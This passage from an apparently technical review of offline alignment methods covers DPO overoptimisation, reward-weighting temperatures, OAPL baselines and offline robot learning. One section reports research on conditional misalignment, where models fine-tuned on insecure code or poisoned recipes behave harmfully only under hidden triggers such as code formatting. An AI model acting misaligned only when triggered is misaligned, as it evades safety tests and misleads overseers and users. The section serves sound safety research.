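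The guarantee for χPO depends only on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match. It assumes that the model can represent the best policy under the combined penalty, that implied rewards are bounded, and that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The ideal β depends on coverage, which nobody knows in advance. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer this kind of guarantee if people's preferences don't come from a single underlying reward.

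Later theory has improved other parts of the bound. In *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, Weng, He and Zhou (2026) analyse a variant of χPO for datasets in which some judgments are corrupted. If 1% are corrupted, their bound on the extra shortfall is of the order of 0.01 times the coverage coefficient, down from 0.1 times in earlier analysis, so poor coverage still multiplies the error.

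### Training past the peak

If a policy exploits errors in its reward, its answers should improve at first and then get worse as training continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for ordinary reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a second, fixed reward model in place of human judges. As training moves the policy away from its starting point, its true quality rises to a peak and then falls. The curve has the form d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting point and a and b are constants.

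In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries. At low values of β, which constrain the policy least, the models usually did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model declined most, and the largest model, when trained with IPO, hardly declined.

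Neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that a model ranked correctly predicted the quality of its summaries. Quality first improved and then declined as the probability of the preferred responses fell, so that probability was not a simple guide either. Rafailov and colleagues also found that the smaller models' implied rewards depended more on length. Length is easy to extrapolate beyond the data, whether or not people would like the longer answers.

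Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the same summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

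With the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the methods perform about equally. The chi-squared term helps when training runs too long or β is too low. Even χPO got worse after four passes at β = 0.05.

The gap is easy to see in a more recent test, because most possible outputs are plainly invalid. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, 2026), a language model receives a request such as "make it warmer" and must answer with two coordinates that set an audio equaliser. The rewards come from about 90,000 listener reactions. The online method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares several new answers to the same request. This table gives the percentage of valid answers to a type of request that was absent from the training data.

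| β | DPO, 0.5B model | DPO, 1.5B model | GRPO, 0.5B model | GRPO, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 81 | 69 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 98 | 10 | 94 | 100 |

DPO widened the gap between good and bad answers while probability shifted to text that wasn't a pair of coordinates. A higher β did not reliably prevent this. The comparison favours GRPO, which received a penalty of −1 for every malformed answer it generated, so its advantage doesn't come from new responses alone.

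Stylianou and colleagues also fine-tuned the larger model on only the best-rated settings, which amounts to using weights of 0 and 1. All its answers were valid, so positive weights avoided the leak here, but its settings scored 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for GRPO and 0.49 for the untrained model with an expert-written prompt.

The best result, 0.60 with every answer valid, came from running GRPO first and then DPO on pairs built mostly from the GRPO-trained model's own answers. These pairs cover what the model writes. The combination was sensitive to its settings, and other configurations of the same model scored between 0.27 and 0.56.

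### What pretraining leaves undecided

Besides missing responses, alignment datasets lack most of the prompts that a model will meet. Pretraining usually lets the model respond sensibly to these prompts anyway, but there may be several sensible-looking ways to generalize from the training data, and the data may not determine which one the model learns.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. It builds on the earlier discovery of *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Mixing in harmless data seemed to cure it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then sampled 100 answers to each of eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?"

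The mixtures looked safe under the standard test. Even with 90% insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

The dataset contained ordinary questions with good answers and coding tasks with bad code, but no ordinary questions in a coding format. These examples fit both a model that writes bad code only when asked for code and a model that behaves badly whenever the prompt looks like code. The ambiguity is the same as in the three-response example, except that here the data lacks a type of prompt.

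A second dataset gave a similar result with a less obvious trigger. Its fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and all its other recipes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on good data helped much more than mixing good data with the insecure code. After fine-tuning on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding instruction, about ten times the rate without the instruction.

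All of this happened under plain imitation, where every example has a positive weight. Positive weights stop the loss from pushing probability towards unscored responses, but they don't control how a network generalises to new prompts. Reward weighting would help only if the rewards identified the bad examples. If 20% of a dataset is bad and scores 2 points lower than the rest, exponential weights with β = 1 reduce the bad examples' share of the total weight to about 3%. That may not be enough, since Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment with 5% insecure code.

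The researchers also tested whether it matters which model wrote the training responses. They used a system prompt to have GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each write a set of obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set with the system prompt in place, then asked it the eight open questions under the same prompt, whose instructions were to answer everything except trivia truthfully and helpfully. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. With two differently worded system prompts, the version trained on its own responses gave no misaligned answers.

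On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially in a similar experiment, but not Qwen3-32B. In both models, the problem grew as the training responses became less probable under the model being trained. The rates may differ in commercial training, because Dubiński and colleagues used small-scale supervised fine-tuning on deliberately bad examples and did not test reinforcement learning.

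## The temperature: how strongly reward changes the weights

A lower temperature gives bad examples less influence. In the earlier example, where 20% of the dataset is bad, halving β from 1 to 0.5 cuts the bad examples' share of the weight from about 3% to less than 0.5%. But a lower temperature also magnifies small differences among the good examples, until the policy depends on only a few of them. The temperature controls how far the policy moves from the data and how many examples it effectively learns from.

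### Distance and effective sample size

Both effects have simple formulas when rewards follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean m and standard deviation σ. Exponential weighting multiplies the density at each reward r by exp(r/β). Completing the square in the exponent gives

−(r − m)²/(2σ²) + r/β = −(r − m − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) + constant.

The weighted rewards therefore follow a bell curve of the same width, with a mean that is higher by σ²/β.

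The ideal policy π satisfies ln(π/μ) = r/β − ln Z, and its KL divergence from μ is the average of this log ratio over π. If rewards are normally distributed, ln Z is m/β + σ²/(2β²) and the mean reward under π is m + σ²/β, so the divergence is σ²/β² − σ²/(2β²) = σ²/(2β²).

The effective sample size of a set of weights is (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². It equals the number of examples when all weights are equal, and 1 when a single example has all the weight. In a very large dataset, the effective fraction is the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight:

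exp(2m/β + σ²/β²) / exp(2m/β + 2σ²/β²) = exp(−σ²/β²).

| Temperature β | Gain in mean reward | KL divergence (nats) | Effective fraction | Effective examples out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5σ | 0.2σ | 0.02 | 96% | 9,608 |
| σ | σ | 0.5 | 37% | 3,679 |
| σ/2 | 2σ | 2 | 1.8% | 183 |
| σ/3 | 3σ | 4.5 | 0.012% | 1.2 |

Doubling the gain quadruples the divergence and raises the effective fraction to the fourth power. The achievable gain grows slowly with the size of the dataset. A dataset of 10,000 examples allows a gain of about 2.1σ while keeping 100 effective examples, and a dataset of a million allows about 3.0σ. The useful range of temperatures is narrow, roughly from 2σ down to σ/2 for a dataset of ordinary size. It is even narrower for small datasets, which is one reason AWR can overfit them.

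An effective sample size calculated from the data can be too high. At β = σ/3, the theoretical value of 1.2 depends on rewards around 6σ above the mean, which a sample of 10,000 almost never contains. In a typical sample, the best reward is a little under 4σ above the mean and the calculated effective size is around 36. The best example has about 13% of the weight, and the mean reward rises by about 2.7σ instead of 3σ.

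Errors in the reward also lower the effective fraction of examples. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, each contributing half of the variance. The measured gain is still σ²/β, but only half of it is a gain in quality, while the effective fraction is as low as if the whole score were accurate. Differences in average reward between prompts also lower the effective fraction, which is another reason to subtract a baseline for each prompt.

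### When rewards are not normal

Many rewards have an upper limit, which makes low temperatures less dangerous. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the standard deviation is 0.78. At β = 1, the formulas for normally distributed rewards work well. They predict a gain of 0.61 and an effective fraction of 54%, close to the true values of 0.65 and 57%. At β = 0.25, they predict a gain of 2.44, more than the maximum possible gain of 1.30, and an effective fraction of 0.006%. The true fraction is 21%, because the best action makes up a fifth of the data and every example of it has the same weight.

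Pass-or-fail rewards also limit how far the effective fraction can fall. However low the temperature, it never drops below the share of responses that pass. As the temperature approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning on those responses.

A long upper tail has the opposite effect. If rewards follow an exponential distribution, in which a few are far above the rest, the effective fraction at β = 2.5σ is 56%, compared with 85% for normal rewards. By β = 2σ it falls to zero in theory, because the average squared weight is infinite. In a real sample, one or two examples with very high rewards would dominate. If those rewards are high because the reward model overrated the examples, the policy will learn from the reward model's worst mistakes.

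### How robot methods set the temperature

Peters and Schaal's algorithm also learns the temperature. After each round, it sets β to the weighted average cost of the recorded commands, so the temperature falls as the robot finds lower-cost commands. In a one-dimensional example, adjusting the temperature made learning about four times faster than with a fixed transformation and helped the policy avoid poor local solutions. On the simulated arms, each local controller adjusted its own temperature.

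This rule depends on where zero lies on the cost scale. With recorded costs of 1, 2 and 4 and a starting temperature of 2, β settles near 1.6 after repeated updates on the same three examples, and the lowest-cost command has 59% of the weight. Subtracting 1 from every cost leaves the ranking and the gaps unchanged, but after two updates β is 0.22 and the lowest-cost command has 99% of the weight. Further updates take β to zero. Motor effort has a natural zero, but reward model scores do not, so the rule does not transfer directly to preference training.

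Another robot-learning method, relative entropy policy search, fixes the distance instead. The developer chooses a limit of ε nats on the KL divergence, and the algorithm finds β by minimising

βε + β ln(average of exp(r/β)).

The slope of this expression is ε minus the divergence at temperature β, so it reaches its minimum where the two are equal. If rewards are normally distributed, β = σ/√(2ε) and the effective fraction of the sample is exp(−2ε). A limit of half a nat therefore gives an effective sample size of 37% of the original, whatever the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies β by 10 and leaves the policy unchanged. With other reward distributions, a limit on the divergence doesn't guarantee any particular effective sample size.

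The third remedy is to clip large weights, as in the vision-language-action training described earlier, which used a ceiling of 20. A ceiling can matter more than the temperature. Suppose advantages are normal with a mean of zero and β is σ/3. Without a ceiling, the effective fraction of the sample is only 0.012%. With a ceiling of 20, every example with an advantage above σ has the same weight, the effective fraction is 33%, and the weighted mean advantage is about 1.2σ. Setting β = σ without a ceiling gives similar results. Lowering β further under the ceiling eventually makes the weights less selective, since nearly every above-average example reaches the ceiling and nearly every below-average one has a weight close to zero.

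### Normalised advantages

One temperature may not suit several tasks because their rewards differ in scale. An advantage of 0.2 may be large in a task with a single reward at the end and negligible in a task with rewards at every step. To remove this difference, *AWLS* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) linearly rescales the advantages in each training batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The weight is then exp(b × normalised advantage), where b is the inverse temperature, so the largest weight is at most e^b times the smallest.

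This also sets a lower bound on the effective sample size. With a maximum ratio R = e^b and n examples in the batch, the bound is 4nR/(1 + R)², which is 46 for b = 3 and n = 256. The effective sample size is usually much higher. If the normalised advantages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is a fraction (2/b) tanh(b/2) of the batch, which is 60% at b = 3 and 20% at b = 10.

Tang and colleagues tested this on policies that turn an observation and random noise into a movement in one step. They kept the pretrained policy fixed and trained a small network to adjust the noise, using the weights to favour better demonstrations. The table gives approximate success rates in per cent, averaged over three random seeds and four simulated robot-hand tasks.

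| Inverse temperature b | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw advantages | 46.5 | 48.5 | 45.0 | 37.0 |
| Normalised advantages | 59.5 | 61.5 | 60.5 | 58.5 |

Raising the inverse temperature b from 3 to 10 lowered results by 11.5 points with raw advantages and 3 points with normalised ones. Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to weights that depend on too few examples. That fits the trend, but it doesn't explain why raw advantages did so badly at b = 1. The only reward was 1 for success, so accurate advantages would lie between −1 and 1, and no weight could be more than about 7 times another. In separate runs, equal weights gave 55.9%, well above any result with raw advantages. Either the critic's estimates were far outside the correct range, or something other than dependence on too few examples lowered the results.

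Further comparisons suggest that the ranking of the demonstrations matters, not just the spread of the weights. The main version succeeded in 62.2% of attempts. Shuffling the advantages among the examples, which attached the same values to the wrong actions, lowered success to 55.3%. Keeping only the better half of the demonstrations gave 60.2%. On five real-robot tasks, the weighted method succeeded in 65 of 100 attempts, compared with 45 for the original policy.

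Adjusting the temperature cannot make up for flaws the critic fails to detect. The researchers marked flaws in 70 human demonstrations of a tube-insertion task and checked whether the critic gave the flawed steps an advantage below the median for their demonstration. It did so for 71% of the hesitations and 64% of the detours, but only 51% of the jerky movements, which is no better than chance. Sharper weights would therefore reduce the policy's hesitations and detours but not its jerky movements.

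With min–max normalisation, one extreme advantage widens the range and makes the other weights in the batch nearly equal. If all the actions in a batch are about equally good, normalisation expands their small differences, which may be mostly noise, to fill the full range. The floor on the effective sample size limits the harm in both cases but doesn't make the ranking more accurate.

### Sampling instead of weighting

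If a few examples carry most of the weight, each training batch gives a noisy estimate of the weighted loss. A batch of 256 examples with an effective fraction of 1.8% is about as informative as five equally weighted examples. One remedy is to sample examples in proportion to their weights and then weight them equally in the loss.

*Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) tested this as a possible fix for a failure in AWAC. AWAC could learn to make a simulated humanoid stand from any one of three datasets, which recorded an agent learning to stand, to walk or to run. It failed completely when trained on all three together, even though the combined data still contained every recording it needed. Across four simulated bodies, mixing data from different tasks lowered AWAC's average score from about 89 to 69, on a scale where 100 is the best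 recorded attempt.

Drawing examples in proportion to their weights made little difference. With large networks and five critics, this sampling averaged 89 on the mixed data, compared with 92 for ordinary AWAC. Network size mattered far more. Enlarging the policy from two hidden layers of 256 units to five of 1,024, and slightly deepening the critic, raised ordinary AWAC's score from 69 to 89 even without the extra critics. Cetin and colleagues conclude that noise in the weighted estimate was not what limited the method's performance.

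Each configuration used a temperature found by search, so the result doesn't mean that any temperature will work. Proportional sampling reduces the noise within a batch by repeating highly weighted examples, but it doesn't change the effective size of the whole dataset. If a temperature leaves 183 effective examples out of 10,000, a policy trained by either method can overfit them.

The effect of network size is consistent with how weighted imitation works, because a small network has to fit some examples less accurately to fit others, and mixed data contains many situations unrelated to the task. A larger network can fit the irrelevant recordings and still fit the useful ones well. Pretrained language models are far larger than these networks, so they are less likely to fail this way.

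### Weights that fade during training

Weighting examples can also lose its effect when a network is large enough to fit every example. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect on that number. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on the label of a test picture about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

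The effect of the weights fades because they determine how conflicts between examples are resolved, and no conflict remains if the network can classify every training picture correctly. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this formally, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) replicated the fading. Penalizing large network parameters restored some of the weights' influence, but how much the weights mattered then also depended on the strength of the penalty. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect, so a weight of zero is different in kind from a small positive weight.

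Reward-weighted training can have the same problem when each situation appears only once, because the recorded action doesn't have to share probability with any other recorded action. A flexible enough policy trained for long enough will then imitate poor actions as closely as good ones. If the dataset contains several responses to the same prompt, they have to share probability, and the weights still affect each response's share at the end of training.

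For language models, short training is probably the main protection against reward weights losing their effect. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. Fine-tuning usually takes 3 or 4 passes through the data, but with the more extreme weights the results took over 100 passes to settle, so the weights still had an effect at the usual length. A KL penalty towards the reference model should also help, because it stops the policy from fitting every example perfectly. However, Byrd and Lipton's experiments were on classification and do not show how fast reward weights lose their effect when a model learns to write whole responses.

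### A language-model test with almost equal weights

In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried reward-weighted regression on a chat model with 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 supervised examples, then trained several versions of it further on about 100,000 responses scored by a reward model. GPT-4 rated the answers to 160 test questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

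| Method | Average rating | A100 GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.45 | not given |
| Keeping responses with above-average scores | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.62 | 64 |
| Reward conditioning | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO with new responses | 7.02 | 730 |

Reward conditioning puts each response's score in the prompt during training. The developer then asks for a high score when the model is in use, and so can wait until after training to choose how strongly to ask for it.

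Hu and colleagues standardised the scores to a standard deviation of 1 and set β to 5, which is the first row of the temperature table. If the scores were normal, the weights would raise the mean reward by only 0.2 standard deviations and move the target 0.02 nats from the data, and the effective sample size would be 96% of the actual size. Most of the actual scores were between −2.5 and 2.5, so most of the weights were between 0.61 and 1.65. A response near the top of this range counted less than three times as much as one near the bottom.

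The experiment was therefore close to plain imitation of the second dataset. A temperature of 1 would have left about 37,000 effective examples out of 100,000, and even 0.5 would have left about 1,800, so the weights could have been much sharper. The researchers report no other temperature.

But the temperature can't be the whole explanation, because filtering also scored below supervised fine-tuning, and it selects much more strongly. Filtering keeps only the responses with above-average scores. If scores are normally distributed, this raises their mean by 0.8 standard deviations, about as much as exponential weighting with β = 1.25.

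The second dataset may have been part of the problem. It mixed the original fine-tuning examples with responses from the comparison data used to train the reward model, which pairs better answers with worse ones. With nearly equal weights, the model would learn from the worse answers almost as much as the better ones. In one published example, the reward-weighted model was asked whether to prioritize creating jobs or technological progress, and it answered only "Technological progress". Reward conditioning used the same data and did best, perhaps because the score in the prompt let the model distinguish short, poor answers from full ones.

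The order of the methods also depends on how one measures quality. Filtering came out ahead of supervised fine-tuning when human reviewers ranked the answers to each question, and also when the ranks were based on GPT-4's ratings. Reward weighting still came last. The reviewers probably favoured longer answers, because they judged richness, clarity and friendliness but not truthfulness. The study is good evidence that this setting of reward-weighted regression was a poor choice, but weak evidence about how the method would perform at a lower temperature.

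### Two temperatures for reasoning models

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a separate copy of the model often writes the responses, and this copy may be many updates behind the model being trained. OAPL, the method introduced in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026), does not correct for this delay. It trains on responses from an old copy for a long time before replacing that copy, so the model learns from fixed responses between replacements.

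The OAPL programming experiment used only two batches of data. A 14-billion-parameter model first wrote 8 responses to each problem, and the researchers discarded the problems it never solved. After one pass of about 400 updates, the new model answered 4,000 of the problems again and trained on those responses for four more passes. The final model matched or slightly outperformed DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting point by online reinforcement learning. OAPL used about 200,000 responses, while DeepCoder used 650,000. The comparison slightly favours OAPL because the researchers reported the best of four saved versions.

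For each response, OAPL minimises

(β ln(π(y|x)/π_old(y|x)) − A)²,

where π_old is the old copy and A is the reward minus a baseline. This is the same kind of squared loss that Richemond and colleagues used for single responses, except that OAPL calculates the baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt. In theory, the baseline should be the log-average β ln(average of exp(r/β)), which makes the exponential policy the solution. In practice, Ritter and colleagues use one temperature in the baseline and another in the squared loss. The reason they give is that it allows more freedom in choosing settings.

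Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, offer a fuller explanation. Expanding the square shows that the method maximises

A ln π(y|x) − (β/2) [ln(π(y|x)/π_old(y|x))]².

The first term is weighted imitation with the advantage as the weight. The second penalises large changes in log-probability, so negative weights can't push a response's probability down without limit. Let ρ be the ratio π/π_old for a response. Setting the derivatives to zero, with the probabilities required to add up to 1, gives

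ln ρ + λρ = A/β,

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up. If λ is zero, ρ is exp(A/β), as in reward-weighted regression.

The sign of λ depends on the average of exp(A/β) over the old copy's responses. If the average is above 1, the exponential ratios would give a total probability above 1, so λ is positive and reduces every ratio, the largest ones most. Sakhi and colleagues call this target pessimistic because it discounts very high advantages. If the average is below 1, λ is negative and enlarges the ratios, again the largest most. They call this case unstable.

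Changing the baseline changes this average, and therefore the policy that training aims for. Suppose the old copy solves a problem 20% of the time, correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, and β is 0.25. The last column of the table shows the relative rise in ρ for a correct answer when A/β rises by 0.01 and λ stays fixed.

| Baseline | Average of exp(A/β) | λ | New success rate | Rise in ρ |
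|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact log-average | 1.00 | 0 | 93% | 1.0% |
| Log-average of 4 responses | 0.73 | −0.10 | 79% | 1.7% |
| Mean of 4 responses | 2.64 | 0.39 | 63% | 0.4% |
| Mean of 4 responses, minus β | 7.19 | 1.14 | 45% | 0.3% |

With a small group, the theoretical baseline gives an unstable target. A correct answer raises the baseline of its own group, so its average advantage is too small, and λ must be negative to make up the missing probability. In this example the success rate is still below that of the exact exponential policy, but the target magnifies errors in the advantages, and the magnification grows without limit as λρ approaches −1.

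With a single temperature, a developer can get a safe baseline only by also holding the policy close to the old copy. Using two temperatures avoids this. Raising the baseline temperature moves the log-average toward the ordinary mean, which makes the target pessimistic. The temperature in the squared loss can stay low, so the policy can still move away from the old copy.

Sakhi and colleagues propose using one temperature and subtracting a baseline equal to the group mean minus β, as in the last row. This guarantees that λ is at least 1. When λ equals 1, the ratio satisfies ln ρ + ρ = A/β, which limits large ratios in the same way as the combined KL and chi-squared penalty of Huang and colleagues.

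They tested the two baselines on Qwen3-8B, using mathematics problems, groups of four responses and values of β from 0.1 to 0.001. At low β, the model trained with the log-average baseline lost most of the variety in its responses and became less accurate, while training with the shifted mean remained stable. The shifted mean was also more stable when the responses came from copies of the model that were 128 or 256 updates old. However, the comparison used OAPL with a single temperature, so it supports the explanation of why that version fails but doesn't show whether the new baseline works better than the two-temperature version that Ritter and colleagues used.

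## Improving on the data: what robots showed

A low temperature moves a policy towards the best recorded actions but adds no new ones. Whether the result counts as an improvement on the data depends on the comparison. A policy can do better than the data policy did on average, do better than the best action recorded in a particular situation, or combine parts of different recordings to get a result that none of them reached.

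### Beating the average and beating the best

Weighted imitation beats the average of the data under mild conditions. Let f be any weight that is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises, and let the new policy be proportional to μ(a|s) f(A(s, a)). Under the data policy μ, the advantages in each situation average zero, so the average advantage under the new policy is

(average of A·f under μ) / (average of f under μ) = (covariance of A and f under μ) / (average of f under μ).

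This is never negative, because f and A rise together. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a policy also does at least as well as the data policy over tasks with many steps. The exponential is therefore one of many weights that work. The proof assumes exact advantages and an exact fit. Its conclusion is consistent with the example by Eysenbach and colleagues in which weighting lowered reward by 13%, because they compared the weighted policy with the separate policies for each task, not with the average of those policies.

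A policy trained this way usually can't beat the best recorded action. When the actions are distinct, like buttons, an exact fit gives no probability to any action outside the data. Continuous motor commands are a limited exception because the policy can average them. If the best command is 4 units and the recordings contain 2 and 6, their average is better than either. Averaging can cancel the errors of a demonstrator who overshoots as often as they undershoot. But a weighted average always lies within the range of the recorded commands, so if the best command is 8, no choice of weights can produce a command above 6.

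### Joining recordings in a small maze

Suppose a maze has three recorded attempts:

- From the start to a junction, then into a dead end, for a reward of 0.
- From the start directly to a side exit, for a reward of 6.
- From another entrance to the same junction, then to the main exit, for a reward of 10.

The best route from the start goes through the junction to the main exit. Nobody recorded that route, although the data contain both of its steps. At the junction, a policy trained with exponential weights and β = 2 already chooses the main exit 99% of the time. The start is harder because the only recording that headed for the junction ended badly. The policy's choice there depends on how the learner rates the step to the junction.

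| Rating of a step | Towards the junction | Towards the side exit | Chance of choosing the junction | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of that recording | 0 | 6 | 5% | 6.2 |
| Average reward after reaching the next place | 5 | 6 | 38% | 7.5 |
| Best recorded continuation | 10 | 6 | 88% | 9.5 |

As β approaches zero, the first two ratings lead to a policy that always takes the side exit and earns 6. Only the last rating leads to the joined route, which earns 10. A critic that predicts average rewards combines the two recordings that pass through the junction, but its average includes the dead end, which a good policy would avoid. Implicit Q-learning approximates the value of the best recorded continuation, so imitation weighted by these values can follow a joined route.

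A real robot almost never returns to exactly the same position, so joining recordings also depends on whether the critic assigns similar values to similar positions, and whether those positions really are equally good.

### Why repetition helped the original robots

Peters and Schaal's arms recorded new movements after every update. In a one-step problem with known rewards and exact fits, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so after k rounds

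πₖ(a) is proportional to μ(a) exp(kr/β).

A single round at temperature β/k has the same target as k rounds at temperature β. In the three-action example with β = 1, a second round changes the probabilities from 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 to 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, and raises the mean reward from 1.35 to 1.76.

The two procedures differ in the examples they learn from. Suppose a robot's commands follow a bell curve with a mean of 4 units and a standard deviation of 1, and each extra unit of force earns 1 more unit of reward. With β = 1, each round raises the mean by 1 without changing the width, so the mean reaches 7 after three rounds. If the robot records 10,000 commands per round, each update has an effective sample size of about 3,700. A single update on the original recordings with β = 1/3 would ideally produce the same policy, but its effective sample size is only about 1. Commands above 7 make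 up about 1 in 741 of the original recordings, compared with about 1 in 6 of those in the third round.

In the maze, repeatedly collecting new recordings and weighting them by reward can replace the value function. If the robot runs the policy from the first row of the table, 5% of its attempts go to the junction, and nearly all of those continue to the main exit. Weighting these new recordings by their own rewards raises the share that go to the junction to 27%, and another round raises it to 73%. The new recordings include the joined route, which recomputing the weights on the three original recordings would never add to the data.

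### Weighting compared with following the critic

With a fixed dataset, hopes of improvement rest mostly on the value function. The last step, policy extraction, turns that function into a policy. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested how much value learning and policy extraction each limit performance in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*

The study used methods that finish training the value function before training the policy, so the researchers could give the two steps different amounts of data and measure performance for every combination. If more policy data helps but more value data doesn't, the learner is not making full use of its value function. The study covered eight simulated environments, with two ways of learning values in each and eight random seeds per combination, for a total of 15,488 training runs. The researchers also tuned each extraction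 method separately for every combination, so a badly chosen temperature is unlikely to explain the results.

They compared three extraction methods. One was advantage-weighted regression (AWR). Another sampled several actions from an imitation policy and took the one the critic rated highest. The third was a behaviour-constrained policy gradient, which maximises the average of

Q(s, m(s)) + α log π(a|s),

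where m(s) is the policy's mean action and a is the recorded one. The first term changes the policy's action in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. The second is plain imitation, which keeps the policy near the data.

The policy gradient did about as well as AWR or better in 15 of the 16 settings. These are some of the scores, averaged over all amounts of data.

| Task and value method | AWR | Best of several samples | Policy gradient |
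|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, implicit Q-learning | 99 | 140 | 191 |
| Half-cheetah, average values | 78 | 89 | 131 |
| Four-legged robot sent to different goals, contrastive values | 37 | 51 | 58 |
| Kitchen tasks, implicit Q-learning | 80 | 75 | 86 |
| One-legged hopper, implicit Q-learning | 53 | 43 | 52 |
| Arm rearranging objects from camera images, implicit Q-learning | 23 | 14 | 20 |

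The largest gaps were on the walker and the half-cheetah, whose data came from agents that explored without a task and so contained many different actions, few of them good. In the four-legged robot's maze, the amount of policy data limited AWR at every temperature, while the policy gradient could also benefit from more value data when its imitation term was weak.

Park and colleagues offer three explanations. First, AWR's actions stay within the range of the recorded ones, whereas the policy gradient can go somewhat beyond it. On the walker, AWR's actions clustered near the middle of the possible range and the policy gradient's were more spread out. Second, AWR effectively learns from fewer examples, because one with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e². The researchers compared losses on training and held-out data and found that AWR overfitted severely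 on a maze dataset of 100,000 steps at an inverse temperature of 3. Third, because AWR's weights are all positive, a large network can memorise both good and bad actions. The weights lost their effect in a similar way in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of weighting. The AWR policies were bell curves of fixed width, which average the recorded actions, so some of their losses may be due to that shape. A more flexible policy could copy the best actions separately, but it could also memorise the bad ones more easily.

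Park and colleagues go too far in advising against using AWR at all. AWR did better on the object-rearranging arm, and in the earlier experiments with narrow ranges of recorded actions, it succeeded where following the critic got no reward. Going beyond the data helps only if the critic is accurate there. The study also covers only continuous actions, and the researchers note that their policy gradient has no straightforward counterpart for discrete actions, where a learner can often choose directly from the critic's estimates.

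### Errors in situations the policy reaches itself

Even a well-extracted policy may fail in situations that weren't recorded. To measure this, Park and colleagues compared policies with near-optimal experts on three sets of situations: those in the training data, held-out situations from the same source, and those the policy reached when it ran. They trained policies offline on six tasks, then let them keep learning from new trials.

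In many of the tasks, the new trials reduced only the errors in situations the policy reached itself. Errors on the training and held-out situations stayed flat, and they predicted performance less well. Park and colleagues conclude that offline methods may already learn nearly all they can about recorded situations. That is plausible, but an error can stay flat and still be large. These policies also used AWR, so the extraction step may have prevented further improvement. Distance from an expert's action is also an imperfect measure of error, since two quite different actions can be equally good.

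A separate test supports the view that generalisation is important. The researchers re-encoded a maze robot's position without adding or removing any information, then trained a policy by plain imitation. The policy's errors on training and held-out situations were nearly the same as with the original encoding, but the robot reached its goals much more often.

Better coverage helped as well. When an expert's actions contained more random noise, the recordings became worse as demonstrations but covered more situations, and policies trained on them generally did better. Another remedy needs no new data. While the robot runs, one can adjust each action slightly in the direction that raises the critic's estimate,

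a ← a + b × (slope of Q(s, a) with respect to a),

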